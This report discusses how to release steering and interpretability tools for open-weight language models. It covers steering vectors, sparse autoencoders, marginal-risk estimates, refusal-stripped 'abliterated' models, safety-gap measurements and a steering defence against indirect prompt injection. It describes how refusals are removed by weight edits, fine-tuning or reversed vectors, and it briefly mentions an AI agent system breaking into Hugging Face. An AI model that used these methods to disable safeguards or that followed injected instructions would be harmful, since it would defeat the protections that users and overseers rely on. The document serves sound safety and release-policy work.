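# Releasing interpretability and steering tools for open-weight AI models

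## What steering and interpretability tools are, and what there is to release

Interpretability tools for language models are programs and data files that let researchers examine a model's internal computations as it processes text. Steering tools change those computations as the model runs to change its output. Researchers use both to find out why a model gives particular answers and to correct faults without retraining it. Some of these tools can also weaken a model's safeguards, so anyone who builds one has to decide which parts to release, in what form and to whom.

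A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns input text into output. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 70 billion parameters. Such models are often called "open source", although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that Meta's licence for Llama also restricts its users. Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and have no access to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that some interpretability research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which an ordinary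 programming interface does not give.

### How steering works

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Unlike weights, they change from one text to the next. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as input. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

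Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering these lists while it runs. The simplest method is one addition:

**new activation = old activation + strength × vector**

The old activation is the list of numbers that the model would have passed on at a chosen layer without steering. The steering vector is a stored list of the same length that gives a direction to push. The strength is a single number whose size sets how far to push and whose sign sets whether to push in that direction or the opposite one. Suppose a layer passed on only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the vector was (0, 1, 2). At strength 0.5 the new activation is (2, −0.5, 1.5). At strength −0.5 it is (2, −1.5, −0.5). The remaining layers process the altered list, which shifts the probabilities of the next word. The parameters stay fixed, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) states, so switching off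 the addition restores the original model.

A steering vector can be made from as few as two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at one layer for each, and subtracts one list from the other. Later work averages the difference over many pairs of prompts. Li and Kasneci (2026) build their vectors this way in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* and say that a small set of contrasting examples is enough.

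*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives a harmless example of steering. Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy and steered it towards pirate speech at increasing strengths. Another language model, Claude, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

| Strength | The answer |
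|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | The style shifts fully and the score jumps |
| 0.6 | Pirate style; most facts right, the galaxy's size wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, some of them converted into nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong; the score is still high |

The useful range of steering strengths is narrow, and the damage beyond it is easy to miss. Claude was not instructed to check facts, so an answer with nothing true in it still passed. Goodfire did not know how steering harms factual recall. The trade-off also appears outside the pirate example. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven kinds of question (about causes, evidence, alternatives and so on). Stronger steering produced the intended kind more often but, past a point, made the text less fluent.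 That point came early for two of the seven kinds.

Steering strengths do not carry over from one set-up to another. Morise tried values from −180 to 300 on a different model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, while Goodfire's experiment used only values between 0 and 1.4. A steering vector published without its layer and scale is therefore hard to use or check.

### Sparse autoencoders and features

Goodfire did not get its pirate direction by subtracting prompts. It took it from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits activations into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept. The network has two halves. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer list of feature values *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *x*:

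*f* = σ(W₁*x* + b₁)

approximation of *x* = W₂*f* + b₂

Training sets the W's and b's, and σ, in the simplest version, changes negative values to zero. Training favors a close reconstruction and a list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. Only a few features are then active on any given token, which gives a researcher some hope of telling what each one responds to. Morise's autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B expands 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and keeps 256 of them active at a time. According to its model card, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* works on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and has an average of 121 active features. Its whole feature dictionary is a single 4.3-gigabyte file.

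Features come without names, so they have to be labelled. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes having Claude read passages on which a feature was active and propose what they had in common. The resulting label is a guess about what the feature responds to, which may not match what happens when someone turns the feature up. Goodfire found that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

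To steer with a feature, a researcher changes its value in *f*, runs the decoder, and adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, raising one feature by an amount *s* changes the activation by exactly *s* times that feature's column in W₂. This is the steering formula with the column as the vector, so a dictionary of 65,536 features is also a collection of 65,536 steering vectors. Morise calls interpreting all of them unrealistic, so anyone who publishes such a dictionary also publishes many vectors whose effects nobody has examined.

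### Why the tools are dual use

The same formula can be used to promote good or bad behaviour. In Li and Kasneci's set-up, a positive strength elicits the target behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the manual for a public website where visitors explore and steer features, describes a slider that works in the same way. Steering can also change refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, use features to strengthen refusal. Morise warns in the ethics section of his paper that a safety direction applied with the opposite sign may increase unsafe behaviour.

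In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to play hundreds of characters, and computed the direction that separates the models' default helpful manner from all the others. Steering towards the default made harmful answers much rarer on prompts designed to draw them out. Steering away made them slightly more common, though the base rate was already between 65% and 89%, which left little room for an increase. A gentler intervention, which acts only when an activation falls below a typical value along this axis, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on the two models tested, with no loss on four tests of general ability. How far a model had drifted from its default in one turn of a conversation was also moderately correlated with harmful answers in the next. The same vector can therefore be used to monitor a model, to make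 it safer or, with the sign reversed, to make it slightly less safe.

Harm can also be accidental. Li and Kasneci found on three models that vectors for other behaviours, such as self-awareness, made the models comply more often with harmful requests. Most of the increase came from a separable part of the vector, and removing that part brought compliance back to about the unsteered level or below it while largely preserving the intended effect. Someone therefore has to test how a vector affects refusal before a publisher can clear it, because its label and its maker's intentions don't reveal such side effects.

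### What a project can publish

A finished project usually produces several of the items below, only some of which the publisher can withdraw after release.

| Item | What it contains | Can the publisher take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and results, often in enough detail to rebuild the tool | No. A retraction does not remove the method from readers' notes |
| Code | Programs that compute vectors, train autoencoders or steer a model | No. Closing the repository leaves earlier copies in place |
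| Feature dictionaries and steering vectors | Trained files for one particular model and layer | No. Removal only makes new downloads harder |
| Altered checkpoint | A full set of weights with the change built in | No. It also runs without any steering tool |
| Attack corpus | Prompts or other inputs that make models misbehave, often with the harmful outputs | No. Copies may also end up in training data |
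| Hosted demo | A web page on which visitors use the tool on a model that the publisher runs | Yes, apart from what visitors have saved |

The altered checkpoint needs particular care because the alteration may have removed a safeguard. A safeguard-stripped model is an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Its distributors often label it "abliterated" or "uncensored". An attack corpus can at least carry a canary string, a unique marker that lets its owner detect a leak or its use in training. The marker helps the owner trace copies but not recover them.

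Removal can still be useful for items marked "no" in the last column. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face host most of these files and can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. A gated release, which requires people to accept terms or obtain approval before they download, similarly limits who first receives the files but doesn't stop those people from passing them on.

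Goodfire's release shows that some of these items can stay available months after others are withdrawn. In February 2026 the company announced that it had retired its demo and programming interface, which had let users steer with a filtered set of features. It chose to leave up its dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were still on its Hugging Face page in September. Recalling them would have been hard because Neuronpedia says it had added support for the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. Neuronpedia also supplied machine-written labels, for which Goodfire's model card had sent readers to the hosted service.

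### From staged release to structured access

The practice of releasing a model in stages goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared the mass production of deceptive or abusive text, and would publish only a much smaller version with the code for sampling from it. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that four research organisations used this time to study the larger models under legal agreements or through a secure interface. OpenAI staff also watched public forums, where they found some talk of misuse and little sign of anyone acting on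 it. Meanwhile, outsiders replicated the model, and one group published its version. The team concluded that "security through obscurity" had stopped being a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the method and released a smaller model. A leak can also cut a planned delay short. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

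Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this kind of staging is too narrow because it only addresses which information to share. When software can serve good and bad ends, no amount of information enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers had published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could do everything with the model, and the rest could do nothing with it. Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them the model itself. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can enforce the use controls, watch for abuse and tighten the rules later. It can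 also offer access tiers, each with its own contents, conditions and eligible users. GPT-2 had no controls on modification, so Shevlane classed it as selective disclosure. An early example of structured access was its successor, GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through OpenAI's interface.

### When the weights are already public

Structured access requires the developer to control the model. The publisher of a steering tool for Llama 3.3 70B lacks that control because Meta has already released the weights publicly. The publisher can put a hosted demo behind a gateway, a service that filters users' requests and interventions, but anyone it blocks can download the model and steer it themselves. Tse and colleagues find the same problem throughout the usual risk-management protocols, many of which depend on a developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.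 Once weights are public, whoever runs a copy has this control instead of the developer.

DialoGPT is a closer precedent because its model was also public, and withholding one component helped only to the extent that users found it hard to replace. Steering tools vary considerably in how hard they are to replace. Anyone with the weights and some contrasting prompts can compute a steering vector. A feature dictionary takes more work. Morise, working as a sole author, trained one on about 77 million recorded activations, which would be a real obstacle for a casual user but a modest one for a laboratory.

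Publishers still decide how easy their releases are to use. Solaiman and colleagues worried in 2019 that easy-to-use interfaces let otherwise unskilled people do harm, and a labelled feature with a slider or a ready-made checkpoint is much easier to use than a paper's method section. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with public material.

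## Judging how much a release adds to what is already public

To judge marginal risk, a publisher has to compare a release with the alternatives misusers already have. For a steering vector or a feature dictionary, those alternatives are mostly other ways of changing the same open-weight model, many of them free.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a six-step framework based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and then the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. They checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations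 do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

### The test in five steps

For a single tool, a shorter version will usually do.

1. Name the misuser. "Bad actors" is too broad, because a well-funded criminal group and a curious teenager lack different things.
2. List what that person needs. The list usually includes a capable model, hardware to run it on, a way past the model's refusals, and a good deal that no language model supplies.
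3. Mark what is already public. An item counts only if this particular misuser could find it and use it. A method in a paper's appendix is of no use to someone who cannot program.
4. Estimate the time, skill and money that the release would save. The cheapest public substitute caps the saving, since nobody needs to pay more than that.
5. Set the gain to defenders against it. Defenders include people who patch software, companies that run models for others, and researchers who design safeguards.

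The result often depends on which misuser the publisher considers in the first step. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that narrowly failed to find it. Those groups could rewrite the code from the paper, so the code mainly helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. A publisher should therefore run the test separately for the paper, the code and the trained files.

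### A formula for expected harm

The steps can feed a simple estimate:

**net added harm = (n₁ × p₁ − n₀ × p₀ − d) × h**

Here n₁ is the number of people who would attempt the misuse in a year if the publisher released the tool, and p₁ is the share of them who would succeed. n₀ and p₀ are the same quantities without the release. d is the number of otherwise successful misuses that defenders would prevent because of the release, and h is the average harm from one success. The formula counts attempts separately with and without the release because an easier tool may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

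The figures in this example are invented. A publisher is considering releasing a labelled set of steering features, some of which weaken refusal. Without the release, 200 people a year try to use the model for a certain kind of fraud and 5% succeed, which makes 10 frauds. With it, 300 people try and 6% succeed, which makes 18. Companies that run the model use the same features to build a monitor, which stops 5 frauds a year. Each fraud costs its victims $20,000.

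(18 − 10 − 5) × $20,000 = $60,000 of added harm a year

Now suppose a free copy of the same model with its safeguards removed was already easy to find. Even without the release, 290 people would try and 6% would succeed, resulting in 17.4 frauds.

(18 − 17.4 − 5) × $20,000 = −$88,000 a year

Releasing the same tool now prevents more harm than it causes. The estimate is just as sensitive to d. In the first case, the added harm disappears if the monitor stops 8 frauds instead of 5, and anyone who wants to publish has an obvious reason to pick the higher number. It's safer to use a range of values and check whether the estimate changes sign within it.

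An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one success could kill thousands of people, a tiny error in p₁ can outweigh every other term in the formula, so a publisher should consider the worst plausible case separately. A positive result also doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and Shevlane and Dafoe leave out every benefit except security, so a publisher has to consider scientific value separately.

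### What was already public in late 2026

By 2026, thousands of models with their safeguards removed were publicly available. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, and Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, counted 8,159 in September. These figures are not directly comparable, because Stokel-Walker's includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic" (after a popular tool for removing safeguards), while Guézennec's covers only the word "abliterated". None of them measures how many people use the models or what they use them for.

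For a publisher, the total matters less than whether someone has already removed the safeguards from the model that the tool works on. For prominent models, someone often has. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1, and the maker of one GLM-5.3 version claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face had removed another version, advertised for offensive hacking, in October.

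GLM-5.3 also shows how much a stripped model can now do. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then tested it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk summarises the scores in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second test, taking full control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on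 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic removed the safeguards entirely, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. For the fourth step of the test, this means that a new tool for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards could save a misuser at most about $1,200 plus some skill and time, and almost nothing if a free copy with the safeguards already removed works as well.

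Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so its conclusion that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do deserves some caution. However, its measurements are supported by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had already assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. There was less evidence of actual damage. On October 6, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence of safety, because a month is a short time and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on private hardware.

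### Measuring what safeguards hold back

A publisher whose tool might weaken refusal needs to know how much the refusal was preventing. The research organisation FAR.AI built software to estimate this. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two rates:

**effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance**

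Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing, measured on 1,111 requests that the team generated. A model's effective dangerous capability is zero if it always refuses or if it knows nothing. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of the model without safeguards minus that of the original.

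The toolkit removes safeguards either by further training the model on a small set of harmful examples or by editing its weights directly. The table gives the biology results for Llama 3 models after further training, the only method the team got to work on the largest model. The gaps are calculated from the published rates.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of the original | Compliance of the original | Compliance after removal | Safety gap |
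|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The dip at 70 billion parameters does not contradict this, because Llama 3.3 70B already complied with 18% of the requests with its safeguards in place, so removing them could add less. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy at any size, so Meta's safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

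The direct edit was more effective, raising compliance to 98% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99% in Llama 3.3 70B. It left the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions almost unchanged, whereas further training made them noticeably worse. Training can also remove refusals by accident. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples with only safe responses raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from 0% to 86%. A checkpoint retrained for an innocent purpose may therefore have lost some of its refusals, so anyone who publishes one should measure refusal before and after training.

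These scores are proxies for danger. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a person could carry out an attack with the model's help. If models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins, the method also overestimates the gap. The team studied only two families of models, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering.

The safety gap compares a stripped model with the original, but judging the marginal risk of a release requires a comparison with the best stripped version that people can already download. If nobody has yet stripped a model, the gap is a reasonable estimate of what a refusal-removing tool could add. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, the published direct edit already brings compliance to 99%, so a new tool that achieves the same adds almost nothing to the model's effective dangerous capability. It might add convenience,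 which the toolkit does not measure.

FAR.AI faced its own release decision because its toolkit contains working methods for removing safeguards. The team published the code, which collects methods from earlier papers, and the dangerous requests, but left out answers to the requests because they would be hazardous. A companion post, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), explains how the team expected the release to help defenders. Standard attacks had helped researchers make image classifiers more robust, and the team hoped for the same effect on the safeguards of open-weight models.

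### "It is already public, so we add nothing"

Publishers of dual-use tools often argue that misusers have everything they need without the release. This is true for some misuses but not others, so the argument has to be made separately for each one. Kapoor and colleagues note that language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models for automated detection of software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had other automated tools and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to depict specific people and there was clear evidence of harm.

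The low estimate for software flaws also rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The first assumption held for a while. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that this head start had ended within five months, when anyone could download a model with similar abilities. A judgement of low risk from 2024 therefore cannot be applied to a tool for GLM-5.3 without rechecking those assumptions.

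Developers of safeguard-removal tools argue instead that a model without refusals is an ordinary instrument. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool Heretic and calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". A startup called Abliteration sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertises it for security testing that other models refuse to do, according to Gizmodo. Defenders sometimes need such models. After an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but this did not work, Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack*. Such analysis involves submitting large amounts of real attack material, and Boudier advises companies to have their own open model ready. These uses count as a real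 gain in the fifth step of the test. They don't show that the added harm is small, because harm depends on the few users with bad intentions.

The main weakness of the "it is already public" argument is that it treats access as all or nothing. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone on a mass scale, and calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". The law firm Akerman makes a similar point about the tool Heretic. The underlying research had been public since 2024, but Heretic automated the process, which now needs no specialist knowledge and takes minutes on consumer hardware. The number of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed grew about tenfold while the method was public throughout,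 which suggests that convenience matters a great deal. This isn't proof, because the supply of open models and the interest in them were growing too.

Small additions can also add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, in which every developer adds only a little risk to what exists, but the total can become unacceptable without any single decision looking wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a misuse takes 100 hours of work and that each of ten successive tools cuts the remaining time by 10%. Each publisher can truthfully call its contribution minor, but after the tenth release the misuse takes only about 35 hours.

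The baseline moves for the same reason. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, but other open models did about as well, so by that comparison it added little. Once released, gpt-oss-120b became one of the models the next developer could use for comparison. The baseline can also rise suddenly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July 2026 US and UK government institutes tested the open model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the browser benchmark that Anthropic later used, and that the model did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. Tse and colleagues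 therefore advise developers to test again after any material change, and warn that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow later.

Shevlane and Dafoe go further and would exclude the argument from the decision altogether. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, even if another group will soon publish the same thing or the existing literature already contains most of it. This conflicts with the marginal-risk test, which depends on what already exists. The two are easier to reconcile if a publisher treats predictions and facts differently. A publisher should give no weight to the prediction that somebody else will publish soon, since it comes true partly because everyone acts on it. But if anyone can already download a file, withholding an exact equivalent protects nobody. For the many cases in between, a publisher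 can guard against many small additions that together add a lot by comparing the release with what was public on a fixed date, such as when the underlying model was released, as well as with what is public today.

Andrew Arditi and colleagues published the research behind abliteration in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for getting around the safeguards of open models, but believed that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing such models. They also warned that better models could make the risk significant in the near future. In November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker "I honestly feel a bit torn" about the stripped models on Hugging Face. The 2024 judgement was about the risk the method added with the models of that time. The same method now works on models that can write browser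 exploits, so the harm from one success, h in the formula, has grown.

### When publication helps defenders more

Security researchers often publish the flaws they find because they expect disclosure to lead to repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers when attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, defenders would not have, and an effective fix can be distributed easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. The table applies them to a weakness in an open-weight model's refusal behaviour.

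| Condition | Typical software flaw | Weak refusal in released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would learn of it anyway | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Yes for known methods, less clearly for new ones |
| Defenders learn something new | Yes, each flaw is a separate discovery | Little, if the model is known to be easy to strip |
| An effective fix exists | Usually, within weeks | Only partly; safeguards built to resist tampering have proved brittle |
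| The fix reaches those at risk | Yes, often through automatic updates | No, because attackers keep the old copy |

The last row is decisive because a developer can publish a more robust model, but a misuser has no reason to install it. Shevlane and Dafoe give a comparable case from 2003, when a researcher described how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the locks, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Released weights are even harder to fix because attackers have their own copies.

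Publication may still help defenders elsewhere. If someone wants a stripped model to attack browsers, browser developers can patch the browsers even though no one can patch the model. Companies that run open-weight models for others can add filters or monitors around them, and model developers can use a published weakness to design the next model. The gain depends on whether a particular defender can act, so a vague hope that the research community will respond should count for little in the fifth step.

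A publisher who puts the added harm near zero because the method is already familiar cannot also claim a large benefit from revealing it. If one more model stripped of refusal does little harm because thousands already exist, one more demonstration that refusal is weak also gives little warning. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise observe that publications meant to raise the alarm are redundant when defenders already know of the problem.

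There is a stronger case that tools for detecting misuse help defenders, though Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can use a detector to train systems that evade it. This risk is extreme for steering vectors, because reversing the sign of a safety vector may be enough to make it work against the safeguard. The reversed vector still adds little for someone who can already download a copy of the same model with its safeguards removed, while a company that runs the model for customers gains a monitor it may not have had. The usual objection to publishing a defence is therefore weakest when such copies are already public, and their availability counts in favour of release.

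## Releasing the code

A steering project usually contains both code that would help anyone who studies language models and code that exists only to make a model misbehave. If a publisher keeps it all in one repository, they have to either release unneeded attacks along with the useful tools or withhold both.

### Dividing the repository

Most such projects have three parts. The steering library records the model's activations, computes vectors from whatever examples the user supplies, and adds those vectors to the activations while the model runs. The evaluation harness sends prompts to the model, scores the answers and reports the results. The attack modules search for inputs or interventions that defeat a safeguard.

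If a steering library already computes a vector from two sets of prompts, a short configuration file that names the prompts, the layer and the strength may be all it takes to turn the library into a tool for suppressing refusals. The publisher therefore has to review configuration files as carefully as programs when deciding what to release.

| Part | Suggested release | What it needs to be useful alone |
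|---|---|---|
| Steering library | Public | A harmless worked example, such as a change of style, with its prompts, layer and strength; tests that use only this example |
| Evaluation harness | Public | A written format for plugging in an attack, a harmless dummy attack, the scoring rules, and saved results to check against |
| Attack modules | Public, on request or withheld, depending on marginal risk | The exact versions of the library and harness they ran with, the names of the target models, and instructions |

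An attack module may call the library and the harness, but neither should need an attack module to install or run. The publisher can test this by installing the public parts on a clean computer that has no access to the private files and running every example. Separate repositories are safer than separate folders or branches, because anyone who can read a GitHub repository can read all of it.

*CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun et al., 2026) shows how to connect an evaluation harness to the attacks it runs. Its AI agents turn papers about attacks on image generators into working code. Every attack follows the same "runtime contract", a fixed format for inputs, settings, outputs and records. The harness depends only on this format, so a publisher can remove any attack without breaking the rest.

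A harness is also much more useful if it comes with saved results. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audits whether a steering vector's effect is specific to the concept it is named after. The team compared one vector with 960 other directions, each scaled to disturb the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount. Nearly unrelated random directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average, so part of what looks like successful steering can come from disturbance alone. The team released its diagnostic code but no model weights. Some scripts recreate the main tables from saved activations and results in under a minute, on an ordinary processor and without the model. Without those saved files, a reader would have to rerun all the interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model.

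The steering library remains dual use even after a clean split, because users can supply their own prompts. The split withholds ready-made attacks, but a capable user can still build their own.

### Where the split leaks

The split fails if the public part still contains what the publisher meant to hold back, or lets a reader work it out.

| Place | What may remain there | How to check |
|---|---|---|
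| Version history | Prompts and modules that the author deleted from the current files | Search every commit, branch and tag, or start a new repository from the cleaned files |
| Test files | Real harmful prompts as sample inputs, with the expected answers | Read every test input, substitute harmless ones and run the tests again |
| Logs and result files | The full prompt, answer and settings of each run | Search for known prompts, then open the largest files by hand |
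| Notebooks | Output saved below the code, even after the author removes the prompt | Clear all outputs, then search the raw file |
| Paper and appendices | Prompt templates, sample answers, layers and strengths; commented-out text in the manuscript's source files | Compare the appendices with the list of withheld items and strip comments before uploading |
| Packages and containers | Files that the build process copied from a private folder | Unpack the finished package and list its contents |
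| Saved activations | Numbers from which anyone can recompute a withheld vector | Try to rebuild the vector from the public files alone |

Canary strings speed up most of these searches. If every restricted file contains the same string, one search of the unpacked release will find any that someone copied in full. That search will miss a single prompt pasted into a notebook, so the publisher should also search for a distinctive phrase from each withheld prompt. The publisher has to finish these searches before making the repository public.

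Saved activations are easy to overlook because they look like meaningless numbers, but anyone with the paired activations behind a vector can recompute it. Luo and colleagues used this kind of reconstruction to rebuild all 960 comparison directions exactly from saved data and a recorded random seed, which makes their audit easy to verify. If a project withheld a vector that suppresses refusal but released its paired activations, others could still recompute the vector.

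Repository checks also don't cover the paper. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) prints a model's shortened answers to a harmful request at four steering settings, and at one of them the model complies directly. These excerpts are mild, but they show how attack outputs can reach readers without passing through the repository. Whether to publish the prompts is a separate decision, and the paper has to follow it as strictly as the code does.

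A final check covers leaks that a search would miss. The publisher gives the public files and the paper to a colleague who has not seen the private part, and asks them to rebuild the withheld module with the help of a coding agent. If the colleague has a working version by the evening, withholding the module would delay a misuser with similar skills and tools by about a day.

### What projects have chosen

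The code for an attack can be the main evidence that a defence works. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a steering defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The defence subtracts a fixed vector from the model's activations on everything the agent retrieves. On the two models tested most thoroughly, an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 18% and 19% of the time, compared with 67% and 73% without it.

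Russinovich released the vectors for five models, the harness, the individual model outputs behind every table, and the attack drivers, programs that search for text that gets past the defence. Russinovich argues that withholding the drivers would hamper scrutiny of the defence more than it would hamper attackers, because the drivers implement published techniques. They also run only against models on the user's own machines. The argument about scrutiny is strong, because outsiders need the drivers to check the success rates exactly. The argument about attackers holds for published techniques but would not justify releasing a driver for a new one.

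Russinovich also tested whether the defence depended on secrecy. Attackers who had the exact vector and could use the model's internals to optimise their text succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes. The vector can be used for harm by adding it instead of subtracting it, which raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed injected instructions from 13.5% to 55.8%. But the attacker in this scenario controls only the text that the agent reads, so they cannot reverse a vector inside somebody else's system.

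In the same project, code withheld by other developers made it harder to compare defences. Russinovich left one competing defence out of the comparison because its developers had released no code. The developers of another had released only its detector, so Russinovich had to write the rest and document where the copy differed from the original.

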